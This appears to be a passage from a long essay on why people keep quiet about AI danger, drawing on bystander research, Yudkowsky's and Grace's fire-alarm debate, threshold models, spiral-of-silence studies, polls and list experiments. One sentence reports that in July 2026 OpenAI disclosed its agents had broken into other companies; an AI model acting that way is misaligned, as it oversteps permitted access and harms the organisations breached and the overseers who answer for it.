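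People in separate rooms can still leave the job to somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, but they can't see others doing nothing. Stalder's figures therefore suggest that much of the inaction in groups comes from seeing others stay calm. If that carries over to offices, a risky plan may be more likely to draw an objection when eight engineers read it at their own desks than when they read it around a table.

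The smoke result is also unusually large. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the emergency was plainly dangerous and when the bystanders were not strangers.

An earlier experiment by Peter Fischer's group, summarised by the British Psychological Society, suggests that the presence of another bystander matters less when the danger is greater. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 percent of those sitting alone went to help, but only 6 percent of those sitting with another apparent participant did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

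Having other people present can even make help more likely. *Group Cohesiveness, Social Norms, and Bystander Intervention* (Rutkowski, Gruder and Romer, 1983) found that larger groups made people more likely to help when the members had a bond with one another, and less likely when they had none. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in during about 90% of them.

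The smoke experiment is a good guide to how strangers react to something ambiguous. The danger of AI is also ambiguous, at least to most people deciding whether to mention it, but colleagues know each other and have years to talk rather than six minutes. So we would expect some silence about AI danger in offices, but less than in the smoky room.

It is also unclear how much of the silence comes from embarrassment. In another experiment by Darley and Latané, participants heard someone in a different room having what sounded like an epileptic fit. People who thought four others could hear it too were slower and less likely to help than people who thought they were the only listener, even though none of the others could see what they did. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, reports that measures of personality and background did little to predict who helped, so silence isn't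 good evidence that someone is unusually timid.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to make roughly the following argument about AI.

1. People who see an ambiguous danger in company hold back, because they don't want to look panicky.
2. A fire alarm frees them. It is poor evidence of fire, and Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was one. He thought it worked by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so it becomes socially safe to walk out.
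3. People who put off worrying about general AI talk as though they will get a similar signal, some advance that makes the danger plain to everybody at once.
4. They won't, because even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first nuclear reactor. Most other people knew less than they did.
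5. Shortly before general AI arrives, experts will therefore still be disagreeing and worried people will still feel silly. Anyone waiting for permission to act will wait until it is too late, so they should act on the evidence they already have.

To support the fourth step, Yudkowsky described questioning a panel of AI experts who had been quite sure that general AI was decades away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, one of which was a robot putting away the dishes without breaking any.

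The second step is about how embarrassment works, and the fourth is about how well experts can forecast. Either could be right even if the other is wrong. Most of the later criticism has been about the second step.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay in her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*. She tentatively accepted that people are less cautious when others are watching, that they take one another's calm as a sign of safety, and that this makes society slower to respond to danger. She called this "fear shame". But she doubted that alarms solve this problem, or that groups need an alarm before they can act.

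Some of Grace's evidence was about real alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm rang as well, but a woman surrounded by calm actors stayed in her seat. The professor who ran it told Grace that it was a real experiment but that his team had never written it up. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm sat and waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace also collected a month of tweets about ignored alarms, including one at Newark Airport and one at a hospital. In a third case, people hesitated to leave a meeting with representatives of the town fire marshal.

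Grace's grimmest example was the 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Witnesses and an evacuation expert later said that some diners had wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke. Grace acknowledged that the alarm may simply have sounded too late.

Tweets about ignoring alarms are a skewed sample, since people rarely post that they heard an alarm and went outside. But people who study fires have noticed the same behavior. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of evacuation research, cites studies in a cinema, where people who stayed put could keep others from leaving. A columnist in NFPA Journal (2017), the magazine of the National Fire Protection Association, asked about an alarm at an airport and learned that the porters ignored alarms unless someone confirmed the emergency by radio. The columnist wondered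 what the alarm was for but didn't ask.

Grace then argued that an alarm doesn't create common knowledge that leaving is acceptable if people sometimes ignore it, because nobody who hears it can be sure that everyone present thinks leaving is acceptable. She suggested more ordinary reasons why alarms work when they do. They wake people who are asleep, the noise is unbearable, or, in a school or dormitory, someone in authority requires everybody to go out and will make a fuss if they don't.

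An alarm also gives a cautious person a reason to act other than their own fear. Grace thought that if she got up to look for a fire because she smelled smoke, her friends might think her foolish, but not if an alarm had sounded. She wrote that any reason other than fear would do, even free beer in the car park. She saw the same pattern in conversations about AI, where "have you seen GPT-3 though?" is easier to say than "it seems to me that AI is scary". (GPT-3 was OpenAI's best-known language model at the time.) Such evidence can make it slightly or much easier to speak up, and it can help some people sooner than others.

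Her other main objection was that groups do not usually sit frozen. One person might ask lightly whether anyone can smell something. Another sniffs and says yes, a third goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried with each exchange. This process can fail, and Grace described a possible example, when she and her colleagues heard an enormous bang in a foreign city. The others joked about it and changed the subject, while she kept worrying and quietly looked it up on her phone.

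She also listed larger-scale dangers that people had taken seriously without any single event to convince everybody. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer before the National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976 and bans followed. Concern about genetic engineering also began with a few people and spread despite opposition from other scientists. Even the bombing of Hiroshima did not bring immediate action, as Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. On AI, a survey she had helped run found that the median machine learning researcher gave about a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, even though no single event had raised the alarm.

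Grace also came to doubt that fear was the right focus. Wearing a cape in public felt to her much like wearing a heavy-duty mask when nobody else was. She expected that leaving a dull questionnaire because banknotes were falling outside the window would feel much like leaving it because of smoke. Being watched makes people reluctant to do almost anything unusual, a wider condition she called being "groupstruck".

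One of Grace's explanations was that someone who breaks away from a group seems to be asking the others to follow. If they don't, the person has publicly claimed a leading role and been turned down. She proposed a way to tell this apart from fear shame, in which someone gets up and says, "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." Saying this would make leaving harder if people mainly dread looking afraid, and easier if they mainly dread seeming to give orders. Her intuition was that it would be easier, but she had no data.

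She also noted that many people are happy to announce their fears. Once a worry belongs to one political side or social circle, members get approval for voicing it and may feel embarrassed if they don't. In a poll of her Twitter followers, more had worried about being judged for taking a precaution than for failing to take one, but a fair number said the opposite. She still guessed that the pressure against showing fear was somewhat stronger.

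### Which points survive the summer of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. This was about as close to an alarm as AI has come, and OpenAI had the most reason to be embarrassed by it. The employees' letter followed a week later, but its organisers may have started work before the disclosure, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the disclosure led to the letter.

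Yudkowsky was right that no event would make everyone agree. People went on arguing after July about whether to pause and whether the companies were sincere. Grace had also foreseen that even if an alarm makes everyone accept that it is reasonable to take a look, someone who thinks it is time to jump out of the window will still seem hysterical.

His prediction that conversation would stay much the same until general AI arrived has held up less well. One researcher described the lunch-table taboo in 2022, and within four years Altman and Amodei were publicly agreeing about pacing the industry. Grace's account of gradual escalation fits those years better. Individuals such as Geoffrey Hinton spoke out first, and each new model or incident gave others something to cite. Grace had written that "Steven Hawking now says AI is a problem" was more like a fire alarm than any technical advance, because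 someone else had taken responsibility for the judgement. Hinton took on that responsibility on a larger scale when he resigned.

But her argument about common knowledge is too strict. Most people need only think it likely enough that the others will understand before they get up, without being certain what everyone else thinks. In that weaker sense, the employees' statement did for its signatories what Yudkowsky said an alarm does, as John Schulman hoped when he signed it.

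The events of 2026 did not settle whether gradual escalation is fast enough. Grace was more worried about AI than most people and suspected that coordinated action would come too late. Yudkowsky could object that a request for research into slowing down, signed by a small minority of staff, is an inadequate response to an emergency. Whether it is inadequate depends on how serious the danger is, which was the original disagreement.

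### Hiding an opinion, and waiting for others

The students in the smoke experiment may have stopped believing in the danger. The economist Timur Kuran studied preference falsification, in which people keep their private belief but misrepresent it in public. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that a person deciding what to say in public weighs the effect on what the group does, the rewards and punishments from other people, and the discomfort of being dishonest.

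In a large group, one voice rarely changes the decision, so someone deciding whether to speak up mostly weighs their reputation against being honest. If a worried researcher expects colleagues to think much less of her, she keeps quiet or says that the danger is overblown. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune recalling this pressure: "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried."

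Each false statement makes the hidden opinion look rarer than it is, which makes it harder for the next person to voice it. Kuran thought that over time these statements also change what people believe. If nobody defends a view in public, newcomers never hear the good arguments for it. Some people who would have held the view then never come to hold it, and they stay quiet because they have nothing to hide. The same could happen with doubts about a danger in an organisation where everyone is expected to be alarmed.

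Kuran used the theory to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part. Opposition had been widespread but hidden, and it became safer to express as more people did so. Hidden disagreement is hard to verify, however. Before a change it looks just like agreement, and afterwards people have a reason to claim they were on the winning side all along. An executive who says in 2026 that he was privately worried in 2019 may be telling the truth, or he may be falsifying his preferences now to fit the new prevailing view.

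A numerical model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter helps show how hidden opinion becomes public all at once. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which uses a riot as its main example, defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins in.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who all have the same worry about AI. Each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must speak before they will. The first employee's threshold is 0, the second's is 1, and so on up to 99. The first speaks, which is enough for the second to speak, and the two of them are enough for the third. This continues until all 100 have spoken.

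If the second employee's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other 99 people are unchanged, the first employee still speaks, but the other 99 stay silent because each of them needs to hear at least two people first. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet a visitor would see a workforce in revolt at the first company and would take the only speaker at the second for a crank.

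Granovetter found the same effect when he replaced the neat row of thresholds with a bell curve averaging 25. With a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 12, about four employees in 100 end up speaking, but with one of 13, practically all of them do.

So the number of people talking about a danger can be a very poor guide to how many are worried. The shift from the quiet of 2022 to the letters of 2023 may also have needed only a small change in a few people. But nobody has measured AI researchers' thresholds, and without measurements one can always invent a set that fits. A burst of talk might instead follow from new evidence that changed many minds at once. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared in those months, which is a good reason to take that explanation seriously.

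Granovetter's simplest version also assumes that everyone can see everyone else and gives each person equal weight. Grace suspected that a single companion matters much more than equal weighting implies. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people often gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room had given it, but mostly stopped doing so when one other person gave the right answer. If the engineer from the planning meeting tells one trusted colleague about her worry beforehand, she may be able to speak up without knowing what the other six think.

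### The spiral of silence

In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann gave the best-known account of why people keep quiet about their opinions. She held that people fear isolation and constantly estimate, from conversation and the media, which opinions are gaining ground. They speak freely when they think their side is winning and say less when they think it is losing. The quieter side then looks even weaker, so still more of its supporters fall silent.

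To test the idea, her interviewers asked people whether they would join in if a stranger on a long train journey brought up a disputed subject. Over the following decades, other researchers asked similar questions about many political issues and compared people's willingness to talk with how much support they thought their view had.

Two reviews found that people are slightly more willing to speak when they feel supported. In 1997, Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan combined 17 surveys with more than 9,500 respondents and found an average correlation of about 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In 2018, Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski reviewed 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. There would be a correlation of 0.10 if, for example, 55 percent of the people who feel supported were willing to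 speak, compared with 45 percent of those who feel outnumbered.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of being in the minority explains most silence. Much of this research relied on what people said they would do in an imagined conversation, which could hide a larger effect or create a false one. A small average effect could also matter a great deal in a group close to one of Granovetter's tipping points. But anyone who claims that a spiral of silence has kept AI risk out of conversation needs evidence beyond the theory itself.

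Matthes and his colleagues found the strongest effect when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours. In research on emergencies, however, bystanders who know one another do better than strangers. The difference may be that friends facing a fire all want to get out, whereas friends who disagree about AI have to keep seeing each other afterwards. If so, it would be easier to warn colleagues about an obvious fault than about a disputed one.

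### Silence without shame

Many people stay quiet about AI danger for reasons other than fear of what others will think, and the simplest is doubt. Some have considered the arguments and found them weak, and others have noticed that every past prediction of the end of the world was wrong. PauseAI mentions the second reason and asks its supporters to be patient with people who hold it, but it mostly treats disbelief as a way of coping with bad news. Some disbelief may be, but an explanation that assumes every doubter is in denial can't be tested by talking to doubters, and it gives campaigners an excuse not to listen to them.

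PauseAI has better support for a related reason, which is that admitting the danger can threaten a person's view of themselves. This would keep a researcher quiet even without social pressure. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio asking why he and Hinton had not considered the danger earlier. He answered that it is hard on the ego to accept that decades of your own work might be very dangerous, and that he probably hadn't wanted to think about it much.

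Lack of time is probably a more common reason. A nurse or an accountant may agree, when asked, that AI could be dangerous, and then go back to a job that has nothing to do with it. PauseAI points out that the arguments take time and effort to understand, and that politicians may avoid the subject for fear of saying something wrong on camera. These politicians are afraid of looking ignorant rather than of looking worried, so a good briefing might solve the problem.

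Other people believe in the danger but see no use in discussing it. PauseAI compares how they feel to hearing a cancer diagnosis, and says that most people can't think of anything they could do because they are neither experts nor lobbyists. In Kuran's terms, they expect their words to have no effect on the outcome. Even if nobody would criticise them for speaking, they would spoil a pleasant evening without changing anything.

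These reasons make private surveys hard to interpret. Suppose 60 percent of a company's staff say in an anonymous survey that they are worried about AI, but almost none of them mention it at work. They could be afraid of how their colleagues would react. They could also be busy and feel helpless, in which case learning how many colleagues agree would not give them more time. To tell these explanations apart, a survey would also have to ask what people expect to happen if they speak.

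Even people who work on AI safety sometimes avoid the subject because they are tired of it. Imagine a researcher on a long flight whose neighbour asks what she does. If she says she is trying to stop AI from killing everyone, she can expect two hours of questions she has answered many times. So she says she tests software for reliability, and reads her book. She isn't ashamed of her opinion and would lose nothing by giving it, but her neighbour doesn't learn that someone who works on AI is worried about it.

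## Do people misjudge how many others are worried about AI?

The neighbour on that flight may well have been worried too, since most American adults now tell pollsters they have concerns about AI. Apparently nobody has measured whether they know how common those concerns are.

To measure how far people misjudge how common a view is in their group, researchers ask each member whether they hold it and what percentage of the group they think does. The true share is the percentage who say they hold the view. The gap is the average guess minus the true share.

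Suppose six of the eight people in the engineer's planning meeting, or 75 percent, think the AI agent is dangerous. If all eight write down a guess of that share and the guesses average 30 percent, the gap is 30 − 75, or −45 percentage points. A negative gap means the group underestimates how common the worry is.

Whether people think they are in the majority or the minority also matters. An engineer who thinks 55 percent of her colleagues agree with her, when 80 percent do, is wrong by 25 points but still expects most of them to back her.

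### How many people are worried?

The true share of people who worry about AI depends heavily on which worry a pollster asks about. On AI in general, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a September survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. In an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, taken on 9–13 October, 57 percent thought AI was bad for society and 42 percent thought it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

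People worry less about AI's effects on themselves than on society. In the same Ipsos poll, 50 percent said AI was good for them personally and 49 percent said it was bad. *What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M. reports a similar difference from a study for the website Clearer Thinking. The study asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 possible concerns. Fifty-five percent expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, and 21 percent expressed low concern. For effects on their own lives, the figures were 35 and 36 percent.

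The participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, and least about AI systems suffering. Forty-three percent were more worried for society than for themselves, and only 2.4 percent were more worried for themselves. This could make worry hard to see, because a colleague who happily uses AI every day may still think it is bad for the country.

Support for AI rules is higher than general worry about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent would not. In the AP-NORC survey, reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.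 *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found strong agreement in all seven countries it covered that AI requires regulation.

Fewer people want AI development to stop than to slow down. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options for the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

The figures on extinction risk vary most. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported in mid-September that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. In the October Ipsos poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction.

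These answers are compatible, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely. But they make it hard to tell whether a guess about other people's views is wrong. A guess that 50 percent of Americans worry about extinction is 23 points too low by Quinnipiac's question and 17 points too high by Ipsos's. To measure the gap, researchers therefore have to use the same wording when they ask people for their own views and for their guesses.

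Polls of general attitudes have the same problem. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compared two 2025 polls. Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans split almost evenly. The Pew Research Center asked whether people felt more concerned or more excited, and the concerned outnumbered the excited by five to one.

### The survey nobody seems to have done

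No published survey appears to have compared people's guesses about how many others worry about AI, or support AI rules, with the true share. The claim that there is pluralistic ignorance about AI is therefore an inference from findings on other subjects.

The closest design is a planned study of Australian university students, listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), a public register of planned experiments. The students report whether they use generative AI and how they feel about it morally, then guess what percentage of their peers use it and what those peers think of it. The researchers pay a bonus to the students whose guesses come closest to the averages, to encourage careful answers. In a second stage, they tell some of the students the real figures. The same design would work for worry about AI with only a few changes to the questions, but moral discomfort about using a chatbot is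 different from fear of what AI will do to the world.

### What people get wrong about climate policy

The strongest evidence comes from research on climate change. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 American adults to estimate what percentage of the country worried about climate change and what percentage supported various policies. They took the true shares from national polls run by the same survey company in the same year, and copied the polls' policy descriptions word for word. A phrase that made a policy sound more attractive than it was should therefore have raised both the guesses and the measured support.

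| What respondents estimated | True share | Average guess | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worry about climate change | 66% | 43.3% | −22.7 |
| A carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, returned as tax breaks | 67% | 36.6% | −30.4 |
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43.4% | −36.6 |
| The Green New Deal | 66% | 37.9% | −28.1 |

A fourth policy, a mandate for 100 percent renewable electricity, had 66 percent support, and the average guess was more than 20 points too low. Between 66 and 80 percent of Americans supported each policy, while the average guesses ranged from about 37 to 43 percent.

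Democrats, Republicans and independents all guessed too low. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points below Democrats', which fits a well-known tendency to assume that other people think as we do. But that tendency alone would have led the policies' many supporters to guess too high, and they didn't. People were no better at judging their own state than the whole country, so living among the people they were judging did not help much.

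Sparkman and colleagues also cite earlier research in which many congressional staffers underestimated how popular limits on carbon pollution were in their own districts. If staffers make the same mistake about AI, a member of Congress who keeps quiet about extinction risk may fear disapproval from voters who would in fact agree.

### What people get wrong about future generations

In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos studied a subject closer to extinction risk. They asked about 500 Americans how many generations into the future they cared about, up to 50. A second group of the same size guessed what the average American would answer.

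The first group's moral concern reached 28 generations ahead on average, and the second group guessed 21. The first group thought that society should consider 17 generations when making collective decisions and that governments should consider 16. The second group guessed 13 for both.

The differences are only about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, although Law and colleagues say that Americans "drastically" underestimate one another here. Some of the gap may also come from using averages. The answers about collective decisions had a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 17. On a scale that starts at zero, that implies many low answers and some very high ones, which pull the mean above the typical answer. Someone who pictured a typical American and guessed 13 might have been nearly right about that person.

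The study also measured generations rather than the share of people who hold a view, so it can't show whether people in a majority think they are in a minority. It supports the general idea that people think others care less about the long term than they do. The climate study is much better evidence for a gap large enough to keep people quiet.

### Could people just be guessing towards the middle?

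Most people don't know what percentage of the country supports a carbon tax, so they may shift their guesses towards 50%. This would make them underestimate any large majority, even if everyone spoke freely.

We can write this as a formula:

guess = 50 + k × (true share − 50)

Here k is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much people know. If k is 1, they guess correctly, and if it is 0, they all guess 50. If the true share is 80 and k is 0.5, they guess 50 + 0.5 × 30, or 65. This gap of −15 points would not show that anyone was hiding anything.

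This matters for AI because support for regulation is so high. If Americans were asked how many of them support independent safety standards, they would almost certainly guess less than the actual 86 percent. With a k of 0.5, they would guess 68 percent. A newspaper could accurately report that people underestimate support for AI rules, but this would be very weak evidence about whether people keep their views to themselves. The same pull toward 50 percent would make them overestimate the 33 percent who see a high risk of extinction, by about 8 points.

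But a pull towards 50 can't make people see a majority as a minority. When the true share is above 50, the last part of the formula is positive, and multiplying it by a k of zero or more can't make it negative, so the guess can fall to 50 but not below it. Careless answers don't change this, because people who pick a number between 0 and 100 at random will also average 50.

The climate guesses did fall below 50. To get from 80 percent support for wind and solar power on public land to an average guess of 43.4, k would have to be about −0.22, which ignorance can't produce in this model. Many guesses clustered around 50 and 25. If a third of the respondents wrote 50 only because they had no idea, the other two-thirds averaged about 40. In that case, the pull towards 50 made the misperception look smaller than it was.

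This is also why the average guess is more informative than the share of people who guessed too low, which Sparkman and colleagues put at 79 to 88 percent, depending on the item. If the true figure were 80 percent and everyone guessed 65, everyone would have guessed too low, but they would all still have known which view the majority held.

There are two exceptions to this arithmetic. The first is that people's guesses may be pulled towards a number lower than 50. If people assume that any proposal starts with 30 percent support and then go 40 percent of the way towards the truth, a true share of 66 becomes a guess of about 44, close to what the respondents guessed about climate worry. Their low starting point might come from the silence of people around them, but also from news coverage or a poor opinion of other people. So an average guess below 50 rules out the most innocent explanation,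 a pull towards 50, but doesn't prove that there is a norm of silence.

The other is a question with more than two answers. The AP-NORC question about pace had three, so someone with no idea what others think might start by guessing a third for each. If people then moved their guesses halfway towards the truth, they would guess that 49 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, when 64 percent do. They would mistake a majority for a minority because the question had three answers. Anyone who runs this survey on AI should ask about one view at a time.

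They should also include a few subjects that nobody is shy about, such as owning a car or liking pizza, and that are about as common as the views in the AI questions. Suppose 80 percent of people have a familiar habit and 80 percent support an AI rule. If people guess 60 percent for the habit and 40 percent for the rule, uncertainty about percentages can't explain the difference between the two guesses.

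### Does the climate result carry over to AI?

There are good reasons to think people might misjudge how many others are worried about AI. Sparkman and colleagues describe evidence that people's perceptions of public opinion can be decades out of date, particularly when opinion has changed recently and the law has not yet changed to match. Worry about AI may fit this description, although it isn't clear how fast opinion is changing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid rise, but the Quinnipiac University Poll found little change between March and September in the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

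People also seem to judge their country partly by the people closest to them, which could lead them to overestimate or underestimate how worried others are about AI. In the October Ipsos poll, Americans under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society. In Russia, older people are more worried. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports a November survey in which 49 percent of people aged 18 to 29, and 68 percent of those over 60, called fears of losing control of AI justified. The overall figure was 59 percent, which the newspaper rounds up to "more than 60". Young Americans who judge by their friends would probably overestimate their country's worry, while young Russians would probably underestimate it.

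The main reason for doubt is that climate change has divided the American parties for decades. Respondents of every party guessed that national support was closer to the actual level among Republicans, perhaps because Republican opposition is so well known. AI has no equally familiar group of opponents. In October 2025, Travis M. found that people's politics did not predict their overall concern about AI.

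Concern about AI may be becoming more partisan. YouGov found that by September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". If AI becomes a partisan issue, the climate result will apply to it better than it does now.

Headlines about worried majorities, common in the autumn of 2026, may have already corrected people's guesses. But newspapers have published polls on climate change for many years, and the gap there was still more than 20 points.

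People probably underestimate support for AI rules, at least slightly, but nobody knows whether their estimates fall below half. It is unclear whether people overestimate or underestimate how many others worry about extinction risk. National figures also don't measure opinion within a particular office. An engineer at an AI company who learned that 73 percent of Americans are concerned about human survival would still not know how many colleagues share that concern.

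### Perhaps the guesses are right

All of this assumes that people tell pollsters the truth about themselves. If they don't, a gap between their own answers and their guesses about other people could mean that the answers are wrong.

For *Underreporting of AI use*, the computer scientist Alex Kale and his colleagues asked 338 university students how much they used AI and how much their peers did. The two answers differed significantly, and the researchers took this as a sign that students play down their own use because they think it looks bad. A student who denies using a chatbot to write essays may still describe her classmates' use accurately.

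The climate respondents could have done the reverse, claiming to support policies they didn't care about in order to sound responsible. People could also exaggerate their concern for those born 700 years from now, because claiming it is flattering. With AI, people could err in either direction. They might hide a fear of extinction to avoid sounding foolish, or profess one because the news covers it so much.

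A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive opinion or behavior is without asking people about it directly. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and show each person a list of statements. Both groups see the same ordinary statements, and the second group also sees a sensitive one. Each person says how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

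For example, the first group might see four statements about owning a bicycle, drinking coffee and so on. The second might see those four plus "I am afraid that AI will kill everyone". If the first group averages 2.1 statements and the second 2.5, about 40 percent of people have that fear. Sebastian Rinken explains that the next step is to compare this result with the answers to a direct question in the same words. If only 30 percent admit the fear when asked directly, about 10 percent of the population is hiding it.

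*Hidden Topics* (2026) sets out the method's two assumptions, that people count honestly and that the extra statement does not change how they answer the others. The list must also be chosen carefully, because a person who answers "all five" has revealed their answer to the extra statement.

A bigger problem is that list experiments are imprecise. If people's counts have a standard deviation of about 1, a list experiment on 1,000 people has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. To have a good chance of detecting that 7 percent of people hide a view, a researcher would need about 6,400 people for the list alone, which is roughly Anthropic's whole staff in July 2026, going by Andrew Trask's figures. If 30 percent were hiding it, about 350 people would be enough.

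*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions. Misreporting typically changed the result by less than 10 percentage points, and on some subjects by almost nothing. If climate policy is typical in this respect, misreporting is too small to explain gaps of 23 to 37 points, so most of the error must lie in people's guesses.

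Blair and colleagues also argue that people misreport a view only when four conditions all hold: they have some person or organisation in mind, think it could find out their answer, believe it prefers a particular answer, and expect to be worse off if they give a different one. Someone who fills in an anonymous national poll about AI at home may meet none of these conditions. An employee who answers a survey from the personnel department of an AI company could easily meet all four. So the answers to the polls described above are probably fairly honest, and a list experiment would be most useful inside companies, although they may have too few staff for it to detect anything except widespread hiding.

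### Has anyone looked for hidden worry about AI?

Researchers have used list experiments on AI, but mostly to measure cheating. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, found that Vietnamese undergraduates concealed cheating with AI when asked about it directly. Newton, at Swansea University, used a modified version on UK students and estimated that 22 percent had cheated in the academic year 2023/24. *Hidden Topics* used the method to look for concealed attitudes in language models. The Australian plan comes closer to the question here, with a list experiment on moral attitudes to generative AI. No published list experiment seems to test whether people hide their fear of AI, or their doubts about the danger.

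A company could learn more from a simpler comparison, in which a random half of its staff answer a survey anonymously and the other half are told that colleagues will see their names next to their answers. The difference between the two groups' answers measures how much an audience changes what people say. Employees must believe that the anonymous survey really is anonymous, so an outside organisation should run it. At an AI safety charity, the same test might reveal that some staff sound more worried in public than they are.

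Then everyone should guess the anonymous result. Suppose 60 percent of the staff say anonymously that they are worried about AI, but only 25 percent say so under their names. If they guess that 30 percent are privately worried, they have mistaken their colleagues' public answers for their real opinions, which is called pluralistic ignorance. If they guess 58 percent, they already know that most of their colleagues are worried, so publishing the figure would tell them almost nothing new. They would be keeping quiet for some other reason, such as what they expect management to do.

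## Why do people apologise for asking that AI be made safe?

Suppose the engineer from the planning meeting speaks up after all and says, "This is probably a silly question, and I'm all for getting this out on time, but is there maybe a small chance that the agent does something we don't want?" She has raised the subject, but nobody listening could tell that she thinks the plan is dangerous.

Her question contains most of the qualifications that people attach to warnings about AI. "Maybe" is a hedge, which shows how uncertain the speaker is. "This is probably a silly question" is an apology for raising the subject at all, however certain the speaker is. "I'm all for getting this out on time" is a disclaimer, made in advance to prevent an unwanted judgement of the speaker. "A small chance" is a retreat to a small probability if she really thinks the chance is large. "Something we don't want"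 replaces her real worry with a milder one if she fears that the agent will wipe the customer database.

If the speaker had real doubts about the agent, she would hedge with "maybe" even if she knew everyone in the room agreed with her. But she would then have no reason to apologise by calling her question silly, or to add a disclaimer vouching for her own enthusiasm.

### What people say

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) asked people to stop acting ashamed of their worry about AI. Several people who replied apologised anyway. One began with "Sorry for budging in", another offered a "very uneducated guess", and a newcomer who had read about AI risk almost constantly since 2023 admitted to being "only a college graduate with a focus on biomedicine". Mentioning the degree helps readers decide how much weight to give the rest of the reply, but the word "only"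 makes it an apology. These people were writing to readers who mostly shared their worry, and they would probably apologise more to a company that didn't.

Soares illustrates hedging with an elected official who asks an adviser how bad things look. The adviser answers, "well I'm not sure whether it's 25%ish or 90%ish risk". That may be accurate, but the official hears only doubt and can't tell that the adviser finds both figures appalling. Soares thought such advisers were still arguing in their heads with colleagues who give a higher or lower number. Another participant guessed that they sound unsure mostly because they fear their position is unpalatable. If so, the hedge is an apology, since the adviser would drop it with a sympathetic official.

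People on all sides make a point of saying which group they don't belong to. The OpenAI employee who signed the July 2026 letter then reassured "my accelerationist followers", and the doubters at safety conferences insisted that they weren't sceptics.

Soares describes speakers who retreat to a small probability, saying "Even if you think the chance of it happening is very small" and then pleading for people to focus on it because the consequences are so huge. Others name a different danger from the one they fear most. His example is "it'd be bad if AIs were used to enable terrorists to make bioweapons", said by someone whose pressing fear is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remarks were along the lines of "perhaps future AIs could help Iranians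 figure out how to build nuclear material".

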